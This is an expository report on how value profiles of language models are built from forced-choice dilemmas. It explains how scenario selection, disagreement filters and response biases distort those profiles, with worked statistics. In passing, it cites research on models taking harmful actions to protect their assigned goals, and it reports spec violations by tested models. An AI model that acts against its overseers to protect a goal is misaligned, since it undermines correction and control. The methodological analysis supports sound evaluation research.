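# Measuring the values of AI models from forced-choice items that were not randomly selected

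## Value profiles and the situations they are meant to describe

A value profile summarises which values an AI model's choices favour. To build one, researchers give the model (usually a large language model) a long series of short dilemmas, make it pick one of two options each time, and add up the picks. The result can be a set of scores, a ranking or a position on a scale. Readers tend to treat it as a description of how the model behaves in general. That reading is justified only if the dilemmas resemble the situations the profile is meant to describe, and researchers almost never choose dilemmas in a way that would guarantee this.

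Suppose a friend has spent a year on a novel and wants an opinion on the first chapter, which is dull. The model must pick: (A) say that the chapter is dull, or (B) say that it is a lovely start. Option A stands for honesty and option B for kindness. A single answer is worth very little. But if the model faces 500 dilemmas of this sort and takes the honest option in 300 of them, its profile shows honesty at 60% against kindness. Do the same for honesty against loyalty, loyalty against fairness and so on, and the percentages yield a ranking. (A statistical model can also turn the choices into an ideal point, a position on a scale that the analyst takes the respondent to prefer.)

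A forced-choice item like this one makes the respondent pick one of a fixed set of options, usually two, each standing for a value. In one real item, from *Think Before You Lie* (2026), a manager praises someone for an analysis that a teammate produced, and the model chooses between giving the teammate credit and accepting the praise. Humans decided beforehand which option counts as honest. Other test sets attach several values to each option. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) describes an item from DailyDilemmas, a collection of 1,360 everyday dilemmas covering 301 values, in which Emma must decide whether to make her health status public. Disclosure counts for honesty, vulnerability, courage, empathy, compassion and love, and silence counts for self, independence and privacy. A model that picks disclosure is scored as preferring all six of the first values to all three of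 the second, regardless of what led to the choice.

"Value" therefore means only a regular pattern of choices here, with no claim about inner belief. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of psychological testing applied to language models, likewise defines a model's trait as a systematic pattern in its responses and leaves open whether any psychological state lies behind it. The pattern may also change with how the question is asked. According to *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026), earlier studies show that models have structured priorities when values conflict, but that these priorities depend on how researchers elicit them, for instance by multiple choice or by open-ended questions.

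A value profile describes a model's pattern of choices over a target population, which is the full set of situations the profile is meant to cover, with their frequencies. The target population might be every request for feedback that users send to a chatbot in a year, or every exchange in a company's customer service where the truth would upset the customer. The same model can have different profiles over those two populations, and both can be correct. In a random sample, a chance procedure selects the situations for the test, and in the simplest case every situation in the target population is equally likely to be selected. A test built any other way can have a selection effect, which is the difference between an estimate from the items or responses that were kept and the quantity in the target population.

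### Where selection enters

Selection enters most obviously through the choice of scenarios. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that designers of capability tests choose questions deliberately rather than at random, for a spread of difficulty, for clarity and for verifiable answers. Value dilemmas have no right answer to verify, but their writers look for tension. They leave out situations in which an honest reply has no drawback because these make poor dilemmas, though most occasions for honesty in ordinary life may be like that. Filters applied after the dilemmas are written can remove still more situations.

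Researchers can measure how far test prompts differ from real use, at least in wording. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares two public collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries that people had sent to chatbots. On one measure of text similarity, the test prompts scored 0.18 when compared with each other and 0.057 when compared with the real queries. A second measure gave nearly the same figures. These are safety prompts rather than value dilemmas, and the paper acknowledges that they might resemble real attacks while being far from ordinary use. Still, it concludes more generally that having enough prompts for good statistical power does not help if the prompts do not represent deployment.

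Writers also make selections when they word and key an item. Keying means deciding which option counts for which value. In the item about the dull chapter, the writer could word the honest option as "say that the chapter is dull", "tell your friend the truth" or "crush your friend's hopes". *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) requires each option to be keyed to its single most dominant core value, named in one to four words. Under that rule, Emma's disclosure might count for honesty or for courage, but not both, and a different label would change the model's profile without any change in its answer.

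Finally, selection can enter through the record of responses. Models sometimes refuse, or reply in a way that fits neither option. If refusals are more common in some kinds of dilemma than in others and the analyst drops them, the remaining answers are a selected set, even if the original items were a random sample.

### Sampling noise and selection effects

Even a random sample usually misses the true figure by chance. The typical size of this error, called sampling noise, is √(p(1−p)/n) for a percentage, where p is the true share and n is the number of items, so it shrinks as the sample grows. For a model that chooses honesty in 80% of situations, the typical error is 4 percentage points with a random sample of 100 items and 0.4 with 10,000.

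Adding more items to a test does not correct a selection effect. If the test writers prefer dilemmas in which honesty does harm, another thousand dilemmas from them will have the same slant. The estimate will become more precise as the test grows, but it will still be biased.

Confidence intervals can hide the fact that item selection left out some situations. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, guidance released in February 2026 by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the broader universe of similar questions. Estimates of the broader accuracy need wider intervals because the benchmark contains only a sample of those questions, and some pairs of models that differ significantly on the fixed questions do not differ significantly on the broader set. This distinction improves reporting,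 but "similar" means similar to the questions in the benchmark. If every item passed through the same filter, the broader set includes only questions that would also pass it, so even the wider interval does not account for the situations the filter removed.

### The size of a selection effect

For a situation drawn at random from the target population, let Y be 1 if the model chooses the value of interest and 0 otherwise, and let S be 1 if the test keeps that situation as an item and 0 otherwise. Then E[Y] is the true share of situations in which the model chooses the value. The profile reports E[Y|S=1], the share among kept items.

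The product YS is 1 only for kept items on which the model chooses the value, so

E[Y|S=1] = E[YS] / P(S=1).

By the definition of covariance, Cov(Y,S) = E[YS] − E[Y]·P(S=1). Solve this for E[YS], put the result into the line above, and subtract E[Y] from both sides:

E[Y|S=1] − E[Y] = Cov(Y,S) / P(S=1).

The left side is the selection effect. It is zero when keeping an item has nothing to do with how the model would answer it, positive when the test favours items on which the model picks the value, and negative in the opposite case. Nobody has to look at the model's answers for the covariance to arise. It is enough that the writers care about some feature of a scenario, such as how much the truth would hurt, that also affects the choice. (The identity also holds if Y is a probability of choosing the value instead of a plain yes or no.)

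Suppose a model chooses honesty over kindness in 80% of situations, and the test keeps a situation with probability 0.1 if the model would choose honesty there and 0.5 if it would choose kindness. Out of 1,000 situations, the model would choose honesty in 800, of which the test keeps 80, and kindness in 200, of which the test keeps 100. The model therefore chooses honesty on 80 of the 180 test items, or 44%, and appears to slightly prefer kindness. The identity gives the same result. P(S=1) is 0.18 and the covariance is 0.08 − 0.8 × 0.18 = −0.064, so the selection effect is −0.064 / 0.18, or about −36 percentage points.

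Only the ratio of the two keeping rates matters. In the target population, the odds of an honest choice are 4 to 1. The test keeps situations in which the model chooses honesty at a fifth the rate of others, so the odds among kept items are 0.8 to 1, which is 44% again. Keeping rates of 0.01 and 0.05 would give the same result. With 180 items, the usual 95% interval runs from about 37% to 52%. With 18,000 items from the same process, it would narrow to 43.7% to 45.2%, but the estimate would be just as far from the target population's 80%.

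Giving every model the same items does not, in general, remove the problem from comparisons between models, because Y depends on the model. A second model could also be honest in 80% of situations, but with its lapses spread evenly over the kinds of scenario that the test keeps and drops. It would score 80% on the same test, and the two models would seem to differ by 36 points even though their overall rates are identical.

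Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, studied the corresponding problem for capability tests, where the relevant feature of an item is its difficulty. If two models do equally well on easy questions and very differently on hard ones, they will nearly tie on a benchmark made mostly of easy questions. They prove that the gap between two models on the benchmark differs from the gap on the target mix of questions by at most L × W. W is the average distance that items would have to move along the difficulty scale to match the target mix, and L is the fastest rate at which the gap between the models changes with difficulty. In 10 of the 25 popular benchmarks they examined, W was at least a tenth of the whole scale. Their target was an even spread over difficulty, a default for cases where nobody knows the real mix, so that count does not measure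 how far the benchmarks are from actual use. The same argument applies to values if one replaces difficulty with, for example, how much would be lost by telling the truth.

### Meng's result on large samples

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng made the covariance identity the basis of a general account of large non-random samples. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, splits the covariance into parts and writes the error of a sample average as

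error = ρ × √((1−f)/f) × σ.

Here ρ is the correlation between being in the sample and the quantity of interest, f is the fraction of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the quantity in the population. Meng calls the three factors data quality, data quantity and problem difficulty. The formula is pure algebra, so it holds for any sample, random or not. Only random sampling guarantees that ρ will be tiny. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) restates the point that random sampling keeps ρ at around 1/√N by design, where N is the population size.

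When the population is large, even a very small correlation can make an estimate much less accurate. From survey data on the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for people reporting that they would vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be as accurate as a simple random sample of about 400. An analyst who did not know this would compute a tiny margin of error around the wrong figure. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) applies the framework to the 2024 election and shows that in a close race, with ρ and f held fixed, the distance between estimate and truth, measured in the analyst's standard errors, grows with the square root of the sample size.

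The honesty example is far more extreme. Its ρ is about −0.42, and by Meng's formula the kept items provide about as much information on the target population as one or two situations drawn at random. This is true for both the 180 items and the 18,000.

An analyst cannot compute ρ from the test alone, because every item on it has S = 1 and there are no dropped situations to compare with the kept ones. Pollsters learn the size of their error when the votes are counted, but no later result reveals the error in a value profile, so someone would have to sample the target population to find it.

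Meng's formula also assumes that the recorded answers mean what they seem to mean, which limits its use for value tests. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a comment on surveys of COVID-19 vaccination, objects that the framework leaves out every survey error other than sampling bias. The formula can still cover the choice of one wording among many if each situation in each wording counts as a separate member of the population. But a misleading wording or a wrong key makes Y itself wrong, which no correction for S can fix.

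### Reliability and validity

The 44% in the honesty example would be easy to reproduce by running the same items again or writing new ones in the same way. In test theory, this is reliability, the consistency of scores across repetitions, versions of the test and conditions. Validity is whether the score supports the claim that someone makes from it. The American Educational Research Association's *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the reference work on the subject, defines validity as a property of how a score is interpreted for a particular use, not of the test itself. So the 44% is valid as a statement about those 180 items, but not about how often the model is honest.

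Validity requires reliability, since a score that varies at random supports no claim, but a method can easily be reliable without being valid. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme example of a scoring method that assigns equal probability to every option, whatever the question, which would be perfectly stable but convey no information.

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models established human questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. Most models answered about as consistently as people do when the researchers rephrased the items, though many became less consistent when the order of the answer options was reversed. The scores also correlated with one another as theory predicts. But models with lower sexism scores tended, if anything, to write more gender-stereotyped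 reference letters. The questionnaires used graded agreement scales, not a choice between two values, so the result does not transfer directly to forced-choice profiles. It does show that scores can be fairly consistent and still relate to behaviour in the wrong direction.

### Two meanings of "selection bias"

In research on language models, "selection bias" often means a model's preference for certain option letters, such as A, or certain positions in the list, rather than a bias in which items are on the test. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) uses the term this way, as do Shen and colleagues and *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025), which reports that some models avoid option D. This report uses "response bias" for a tendency to answer toward one end of a scale, or with one label, whatever the item says. It uses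 "selection" only for keeping or dropping items and responses.

Showing every item with its options in both orders (counterbalancing) makes a preference for one position cancel out in the average. Item selection needs a different remedy, because counterbalancing doesn't account for the 720 situations in the example where the model would have been honest but which never became items.

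## How test scenarios are generated and filtered

Researchers who need thousands of value dilemmas usually have a language model write them. They start from a list of values, moral rules or everyday actions and prompt the model to turn each one into a scenario. Then they filter the results, for example by removing near-duplicates, scenarios that seem too easy and values that come up too rarely. Every step changes which situations are likely to reach the final test.

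In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) mainly looked for flaws in model specifications, the documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave. If two principles in a specification conflict, or one of them is vague, training gives mixed signals and models may behave differently. The researchers therefore generated over 410,000 scenarios, compared the answers of twelve models and kept the scenarios on which the models differed most. They also used the kept scenarios to describe which values each company's models favour, and the selection matters for this second use.

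### Seeds

Zhang and colleagues took their seeds from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They randomly drew 150,000 of the about 5.5 million possible pairs of values, rather than sampling from situations. The paper mentions no weighting by frequency, so rare values presumably had the same chance of being drawn as common ones. Values that often conflict in real requests were also no more likely to be paired than values that rarely do. A value that other companies' models often express could be included only if Claude had expressed it too.

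Other projects start from seeds with no link to usage. ConflictScope, the tool presented in *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (Liu, Ghate and colleagues, 2026), starts from a list of values that the user supplies. For *DailyDilemmas*, Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2024) sampled everyday actions, such as eating food one dislikes, from Social Chemistry, a collection of social norms. For *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) based their MoralChoice survey on ten rules of common morality, including "do not kill" and "do not deceive", and designed every scenario so that at least one of the two actions breaks a rule.

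The seeds limit what a profile can describe. A choice between a better-paid job and more free time breaks none of the ten rules, so it cannot become a MoralChoice item, however often people ask chatbots about it. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios*, the MoralChoice team's summary of the work, lists the study's exclusive focus on norm violations as a limitation, along with its use of only English and of isolated questions instead of ongoing dialogues.

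### Writing the scenarios

For each pair of values, Zhang and colleagues prompted a model to write a user question that forces an assistant to trade one value off against the other. The first versions were often too mild to push the tested models toward either side, so the researchers had the generating model rewrite each question twice, once leaning "extremely" toward one value and once toward the other. In one rewritten question, a user who is about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph stating that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. After this step, about two thirds of the questions came from users who had already made up their minds.

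Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 each wrote about a third of the scenarios. Each model tended towards its own style and topics, so the pool was more varied than if one model had written it all. All three were also among the twelve models that later answered the questions. Breaking down the results by writer would show whether models behave differently on scenarios they wrote themselves.

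Three questions for each of 150,000 pairs would make 450,000, but the pool held just over 410,000 because the generating models refused some requests and left others incomplete. Safety measures blocked many requests for high-risk scenarios, so the losses were not random. The researchers note that genuine biological and chemical dangers are underrepresented as a result. A profile from this pool therefore provides little evidence about how models weigh helpfulness against catastrophic harm.

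The prompt used to write the DailyDilemmas scenarios filters out easy cases. GPT-4 wrote one dilemma per seed action, each with a background, a conflict point that makes the decision hard, and a question. For example, the background might be that you are a guest and your friend serves a dish you dislike. The conflict point might be that your friend put a lot of effort into the meal and you don't want to offend them, and the question would be whether you force yourself to eat. This procedure doesn't produce dinners where the guest likes the food or the host doesn't mind if it goes uneaten.

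GPT-4 also named the values at stake, and some appeared far more often than others. Among the values that correspond to one of Aristotle's virtues, truthfulness accounted for more than half, courage for 22% and patience for 12%. Chiu and colleagues attribute the imbalance to GPT-4's preferences, though the seeds may have contributed. When they compare models, they adjust for it by dividing the scores on each value by the number of times that value occurs.

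This adjustment corrects for how often truthfulness appears but not for which values it is set against. If GPT-4 usually sets truthfulness against a friend's feelings and seldom against money, then a model's truthfulness score mostly reflects how it chooses between truthfulness and a friend's feelings. The reported scores, 9.4% toward truthfulness for GPT-4-turbo and 9.7% away from it for Mixtral-8x7B, depend on that mix of opposing values. A different generating model could have produced a different mix, and the gap between the two scores might have been larger or smaller.

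### Duplicates, rare values and quotas

Removing duplicates can make the frequencies of situations in a test differ from those in the target population. If users ask for feedback on their writing a thousand times as often as they ask whether to report a colleague, a test that keeps one scenario of each kind gives the two equal weight.

To remove near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues converted each scenario into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. An algorithm then built the final set by repeatedly adding the scenario farthest from everything already in it, and stopped once every remaining scenario was close to one in the set. This procedure thins out crowded topics and keeps unusual scenarios, which the researchers wanted for variety. They also weighted the distances by how much the tested models disagreed, so that among several similar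 scenarios, the one that divided the models most was the most likely to stay. The removal of duplicates is therefore a form of response-dependent selection, in which whether an item is kept depends on how the tested models answered it.

For DailyDilemmas, Chiu and colleagues generated over 50,000 dilemmas and excluded every value that appeared in fewer than 100 of them, which left 301 values. They then sorted the dilemmas into 17 topics and sampled 80 from each, for a total of 1,360.

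The threshold of 100 dilemmas per value applied to the large pool, not to the final set, so it does not guarantee much data on each value. A value that appeared in exactly 100 of 50,000 dilemmas would appear in only about three of the final 1,360, depending on the topic quotas. A model's score on such a value is almost uninformative. The quotas give each of the 17 topics an equal share of the test, which is sensible for covering a wide range of topics. Someone who knows how common each topic really is can easily correct for the equal shares by weighting the topics, but this does not change the conflicts within each topic, which came from GPT-4.

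Chiu and colleagues compared their dilemmas with 30 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They found the three closest dilemmas for each post and judged about half of these 90 matches to be similar. In five posts with close matches, about 60% of the values that GPT-4 had named also appeared in readers' comments. This is decent evidence that the dilemmas resemble problems people have, but not that each kind of problem appears as often in the test set as it does in life. A test set could contain a good match for every post on the forum and still have ten times too many dilemmas about honesty.

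The 1,360 dilemmas can show, for example, whether one model picks truthfulness more often than another on everyday conflicts written by GPT-4 and spread evenly over 17 topics. They don't measure how often either model would put truthfulness first in real conversations with users.

### Keeping the scenarios on which models disagree

The twelve models in the stress test were five Claude models, five OpenAI models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. They answered in free text, so the scenarios are not forced-choice items, but applying the same filter to forced-choice items would distort them in the same way. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus described possible answers for each of the two values, on a scale from 0 (extremely opposed to the value) to 6 (extremely in favour). Zhang and colleagues used these descriptions as a rubric to score all twelve answers on both values.

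Their disagreement score for a scenario x is

D(x) = max(SD₁, SD₂),

where SD₁ is the standard deviation of the twelve scores on one value and SD₂ the standard deviation on the other. A scenario counted as high-disagreement if D(x) was at least 1.5. If six models score 2 on a value and the other six score 5, the standard deviation is exactly 1.5, so an even split passes with a gap of three points. The paper puts the number of scenarios with substantial divergence among most models at over 70,000. The final high-disagreement set, after the removal of near-duplicates, has 43,960, or about 11% of the pool.

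The filter works for finding flaws in specifications: someone reading scenarios by hand for contradictions will find far more of them in the filtered set. The researchers had three models judge, by majority vote, whether answers from the five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's published specification. In a random sample of 1,000 scenarios from the full pool, the judges found that all five models had violated the specification in 1.1% of cases. The rate was 3.6% in the high-disagreement set and 5.1% in a similar set built from disagreement among the OpenAI models alone. It was 0.7% in the scenarios where those models disagreed least and 9.7% where they disagreed most. The judges agreed with one another only moderately, which the researchers take as a further sign that the specification is ambiguous.

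Zhang and colleagues also use the high-disagreement set to measure value priorities. Claude 4 Opus listed the values that set each model's responses apart from the others', and the researchers sorted these into 26 categories and counted them. Claude models stood out for ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity, Gemini and Grok for emotional depth and critical thinking, and OpenAI's models for efficiency and professional excellence. These provider patterns come only from scenarios that divided the models, and within each scenario only a model's distinctive values count toward its total. A value that all twelve models express to the same degree therefore does not appear in the profiles, even if it guides most of what they write.

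### How a disagreement filter changes a profile

The effect is clearest with two models and forced choices. Suppose model P chooses honesty over kindness in 90% of situations and model Q does so in 80%, independently. P chooses honesty while Q chooses kindness in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of situations, and the reverse happens in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%, so the models disagree in 26%.

If a test keeps only that 26%, P chooses honesty on 18/26 = 69% of the items and Q on 8/26 = 31%. The gap between them grows from 10 points to 38, and Q seems to prefer kindness even though it chooses honesty on four out of five items in the full set.

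Q's 31% depends partly on the model it is compared with. When two models disagree on an item with two options, exactly one of them picks honesty, so their shares of honest choices on these items must add up to 100%. If the other model chose honesty in 60% of situations, the same filter would give Q a score of 73%, and Q would look unkind rather than dishonest.

The size of the distortion follows from a short calculation that does not need the independence assumption. Let p and q be the two models' true rates of choosing honesty, and d the share of situations in which they disagree. Situations where both choose honesty count equally toward p and q, so they cancel in the difference:

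p − q = P(only P chooses honesty) − P(only Q chooses honesty).

Dividing both sides by d turns the right side into the gap among the kept items, which is therefore the true gap divided by d. In the example, the filter increases the gap from 10 points to 10 / 0.26, or about 38 points.

With two models, the filter preserves the direction of the difference but exaggerates its size. The exaggeration is worst for models that are nearly alike. Suppose Q chooses kindness wherever P does, and in a further 10% of situations. The true rates of choosing honesty are still 90% for P and 80% for Q, but the models now disagree in only 10% of situations, and P chooses honesty in all of them. On the filtered test, P would choose honesty 100% of the time and Q 0%.

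Filtering also hides the overall level of honesty. Two independent models that choose honesty in 99% and 97.8% of situations would also score 69% and 31% after filtering, and so would a pair that choose it in 50% and 31%. The filtered scores alone can't distinguish two extremely honest models from two that choose kindness at least half the time.

The stress test is a milder case because it uses twelve models and graded scores, and no two models' scores have to add up to 100%. But it also removes scenarios in which all the models lean the same way. If a forced-choice test with twelve models kept only items that split them six to six, the models would choose honesty 50% of the time on average, however honest they were.

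With twelve models, the filter may not preserve even the direction of a difference between two of them. Two models can differ consistently on scenarios where the other ten agree, but many of those scenarios will fall short of the threshold. If eleven models give the same score, the scenario passes only if the twelfth scores six points away, at the opposite end of the scale, whereas an even split needs a gap of only three points. Scenarios that divide the models into groups of similar size therefore pass far more easily than scenarios that isolate a single model. The study found that models from the same company tend to express similar values, so many of these groups probably follow company lines, and the filter may account for part of the clear separation between providers.

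The provider patterns may still be real, since five Claude models are unlikely to lean the same way over tens of thousands of scenarios by accident. But the counts only support the claim that Claude models tend to differ from the others by expressing ethical responsibility *where these models strongly diverge*. They don't show that ethical responsibility comes first in most of Claude's answers, or that OpenAI's models give it little weight. The researchers already drew random scenarios from the full pool for their compliance check. Counting values in such a sample would show how much of the difference remains without the filter.

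### Filters based on human judgement

Researchers can filter scenarios using people's judgements instead of the tested models' answers. MoralChoice has two sets of items built this way. For the low-ambiguity set, GPT-4 wrote 1,142 scenarios with one good and one bad action, and Scherrer and colleagues removed duplicates and incoherent cases. Three annotators then judged whether one action was clearly preferable. The researchers dropped the scenarios that a majority found ambiguous and kept 687. In one, a driver approaches a pedestrian crossing the street and can either slow down or accelerate and hit the pedestrian.

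In the high-ambiguity set, both actions in each scenario are potentially bad. In one, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks for help to die, and the choice is to assist or to refuse. The researchers wrote 100 scenarios by hand, ten for each moral rule, and had an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, generate 2,000 more on that pattern. They reviewed these themselves for duplicates and incoherence and ended up with 680.

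The same 28 models answered the two sets very differently. On the clear scenarios, most chose the commonsense action with high probability. On the ambiguous ones, most were uncertain, though several of the larger models, including GPT-4 and two Claude models, had clear leanings, with an average split of roughly 80 to 20. Results from the clear set alone would have suggested that language models hold firm and nearly identical moral views, and results from the ambiguous set alone would have suggested that most hold hardly any.

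The clear scenarios can reveal departures from widely shared norms. In some of them, at least seven of the 28 models strongly preferred the worse action, which was often cheating in a sport or a game. The ambiguous scenarios can show which way a model leans when the designers see no obvious answer. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) treats the distinction between clear and ambiguous items as basic, because only clear items can be answered wrongly.

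Pooling the two sets makes the result harder to interpret. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) measures the similarity of two models by the share of all 1,367 scenarios on which they choose the same action. Suppose two models agree on 95% of the clear scenarios and 55% of the ambiguous ones. Their pooled agreement is 75% because the sets are almost equal in size. If nine in ten real situations were clear, it would be 91%. The near-equal mix results from how many scenarios passed two separate reviews and is not an estimate of how often people face hard moral choices. Researchers can still use the pooled figure to compare pairs of models on this fixed set.

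*Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses people's responses to decide which value an item measures. The researchers took items from two test sets that annotators had labelled with values and asked people how similar each text was to their own thoughts. Only 5% of the items from one set and 10% from the other matched their label, meaning that people who held the labelled value rated the text as more similar to their own thoughts than others did.

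To build their own test, Han and colleagues started with real questions that people had put to chatbots, a Reddit forum or the advice column Dear Abby. A language model filtered out harmful questions and those unlikely to reveal differences in values, and a manual review reduced the rest to 104. GPT-4o wrote five different responses to each question, making 520 items. About 46 people rated each item on a six-point scale for how close the response was to their own thinking, and also filled in an established questionnaire about their values. An item counts toward a value only if its ratings correlate at 0.3 or more with people's questionnaire scores for that value. The tested models rate the same responses on the same scale, so these are not forced-choice items either.

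The starting questions are closer to real use than any that GPT-4 invents from a seed, but the filter for "value-laden" questions removes most ordinary requests, and 104 questions is a small set. A response that nearly everyone agrees with, or nearly everyone rejects, cannot pass the correlation rule, because a correlation needs variation. The remaining responses are those on which people with different values differ. The stress test also excludes consensus, but among the tested models rather than among human raters.

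Some items probably passed the filter by luck. With 46 raters and no real relationship, a correlation beyond 0.3 in either direction occurs about 4% of the time. The 520 items and ten values give 5,200 combinations, so chance alone could produce up to about 220 correlations of that size. Han and colleagues found 549. Models' answers to the items for each value are also consistent with one another, which suggests that the test is not mostly noise. But a fresh group of raters would probably produce weaker correlations for many of the kept items, because the threshold favours items whose correlations were strong by chance.

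Value Portrait can support the claim that a model endorses the kinds of response that people with high benevolence scores, for example, endorse. By this measure, most of the 44 tested models put benevolence, security and self-direction above power, achievement and tradition. The claim assumes that a response which distinguishes people by how strongly they hold a value also distinguishes models in this way, and the ratings from people cannot test this assumption.

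### When non-random selection is the right design

One example is enough to show that a flaw exists. A single scenario in which no answer satisfies both of two principles in a specification proves that they contradict each other, however the scenario was found. Searching where problems are likely is more efficient. This reasoning applies to most of the stress test and to any search for a dangerous behaviour that should never occur.

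Deliberate selection also makes sense when important situations are rare. If 2% of the situations in a target population are medical emergencies, a random test of 200 items would include about four of them, too few to show how the model behaves in emergencies. A researcher could instead test 100 emergencies and 100 other situations, each drawn at random from its group. This gives enough emergencies to measure, and weighting each group's result by its share of the population still gives a fair estimate for the whole. For example, if the model chooses honesty in 60% of the emergencies and 90% of the other situations, the plain average is 75%, but the weighted average is 0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 90% = 89.4%.

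A third use is comparing models. A short test meant only to rank models can reasonably leave out items that every model answers alike, because they don't help tell the models apart. Some evidence suggests that rankings are more stable than scores. Didenko and colleagues gave twenty models scenarios on two scales of cultural values and found that the order of the models largely held across changes in role, topic, language and sampling settings, even when scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. They conclude that scores need to be reported with the mix of items behind them. However, their items all came from one design and they applied no disagreement filter, so their finding doesn't establish that rankings survive such a filter.

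The emergency example works because the researcher knows each situation's chance of being on the test and no chance is zero. An analyst can then use those chances to weight the items, or build the selection rule into the likelihood of a statistical model. A cut-off such as D(x) ≥ 1.5 gives every scenario below it a zero chance of selection, and weighting the remaining scenarios cannot recover how the models answered the discarded ones. Correcting for the cut-off therefore requires data from the discarded scenarios. In the stress test, all twelve models answered those scenarios, because the disagreement score is computed from their answers.

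## Answer habits that can look like values

Even a test with a fair sample of situations can produce a false profile if its items always put the same value in the same position. Suppose a model has no preference between honesty and kindness, but a response bias leads it to choose B in 70% of dilemmas, regardless of what B is. It will score 70% on honesty if the writers always list the honest option as B, and 30% if they always list it as A.

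This distortion is also a selection effect. Each dilemma can be written as two items, one with the honest option as A and one with it as B, and a test that uses only one version of each dilemma leaves out half of the possible items.

An item's wording can also determine whether yes or no is the honest answer. The honest answer to "Should you tell your friend that the chapter is dull?" is yes, but to "Should you keep your opinion to yourself?" it is no. People tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire puts to them, which psychologists call acquiescence, but models don't consistently do the same. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reviews two earlier studies of response bias in models. Tjuatja and colleagues (2024) gave nine models 2,578 pairs of questions and found that the models generally did not show human-like response biases. Braun (2025)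 tested models on 37,975 question variants built on legal texts and found a leaning toward "no" in English. The 2026 paper's own results suggest that current models, including ones that reason before answering, still strongly favour one answer. If yes is always the honest answer on a test, a model that leans toward "no" would look dishonest.

### Separating a trait from a response bias

Psychologists deal with this problem by adding reverse-keyed items, on which agreeing lowers the trait score. In a neuroticism questionnaire, agreeing with "I worry about things" raises the score and agreeing with "I keep my cool" lowers it. A person who worries a lot will agree with the first and disagree with the second, while a person who agrees with everything will agree with both.

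Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, write this idea as a formula for a single answer:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε.

Here x is the answer, m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a scale from 1 to 5), and θ is the respondent's position on the trait. The sign k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The response bias is b, and ε is noise that varies from item to item. Since k does not multiply b, the bias shifts answers to both kinds of item in the same direction.

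Over many items the noise mostly cancels. The average answer to the forward-keyed items is then F = θ + b, and the average answer to the reverse-keyed items is R = 2m − θ + b. Subtracting one from the other removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m.

Half the difference between the two averages therefore gives the respondent's distance from the midpoint on the trait. Subtracting the midpoint from half the sum of the averages gives the bias.

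A neutral model (θ = 3) with a bias of +0.8 averages 3.8 on both the forward and the reverse items. Before scoring, the analyst subtracts each reverse-item answer from 6 so that a high number always means more of the trait, which changes the reverse average to 2.2. The model would therefore score well above the midpoint on a test made only of forward items and well below it on a test made only of reverse items. Applied to both averages before recoding, the formulas correctly give a trait of 3 + (3.8 − 3.8)/2 = 3 and a bias of 3.8 − 3 = 0.8.

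If a share p of the items is reverse-keyed, the model's score is 3 + 0.8(1 − 2p). A test with a quarter of its items reversed would give 3.4. Whoever chooses the items can give this neutral model any score from 2.2 to 3.8 without changing its answers.

The same reasoning applies to forced choices, where k records which label stands for the trait. For example, in a choice between two lotteries, the riskier one can be A or B. If the labels are swapped, a respondent who likes risk will change letters to keep choosing the riskier lottery, while a respondent who likes the letter B will still choose B.

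### Fifty-six models on human tests

Meyer and colleagues applied the formula to 56 models, 46 with open weights and ten proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI. The models answered 29 instruments, each a scale or task that measures a single trait. Five came from a 300-item personality questionnaire that 20,993 people had also completed. The other 24, which 1,507 people had completed, measure attitudes to risk through questionnaires and tasks such as choosing between lotteries. In the main analysis, each model answered each item in a new conversation.

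The correlation between respondents' forward and reverse averages, calculated before recoding, shows whether they differ mainly in the trait or in response bias. If they differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward averages will have low reverse averages, so the correlation will be negative. If they differ mainly in response bias, both averages will rise and fall together, so it will be positive. On the five personality scales, the correlations ran from −0.69 to −0.82 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in models.

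These correlations convert directly into shares of variance. Let σθ² be the variance of the trait across respondents and σb² the variance of the bias. The trait enters F and R with opposite signs and the bias with the same sign, so their covariance is σb² − σθ². With enough items, each average has a variance of σb² + σθ². The correlation ρ is the first quantity divided by the second, and rearranging gives

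σb² / (σb² + σθ²) = (1 + ρ)/2.

By this calculation, response bias accounts for 81–90% of the variation between models, against 9–16% of the variation between people.

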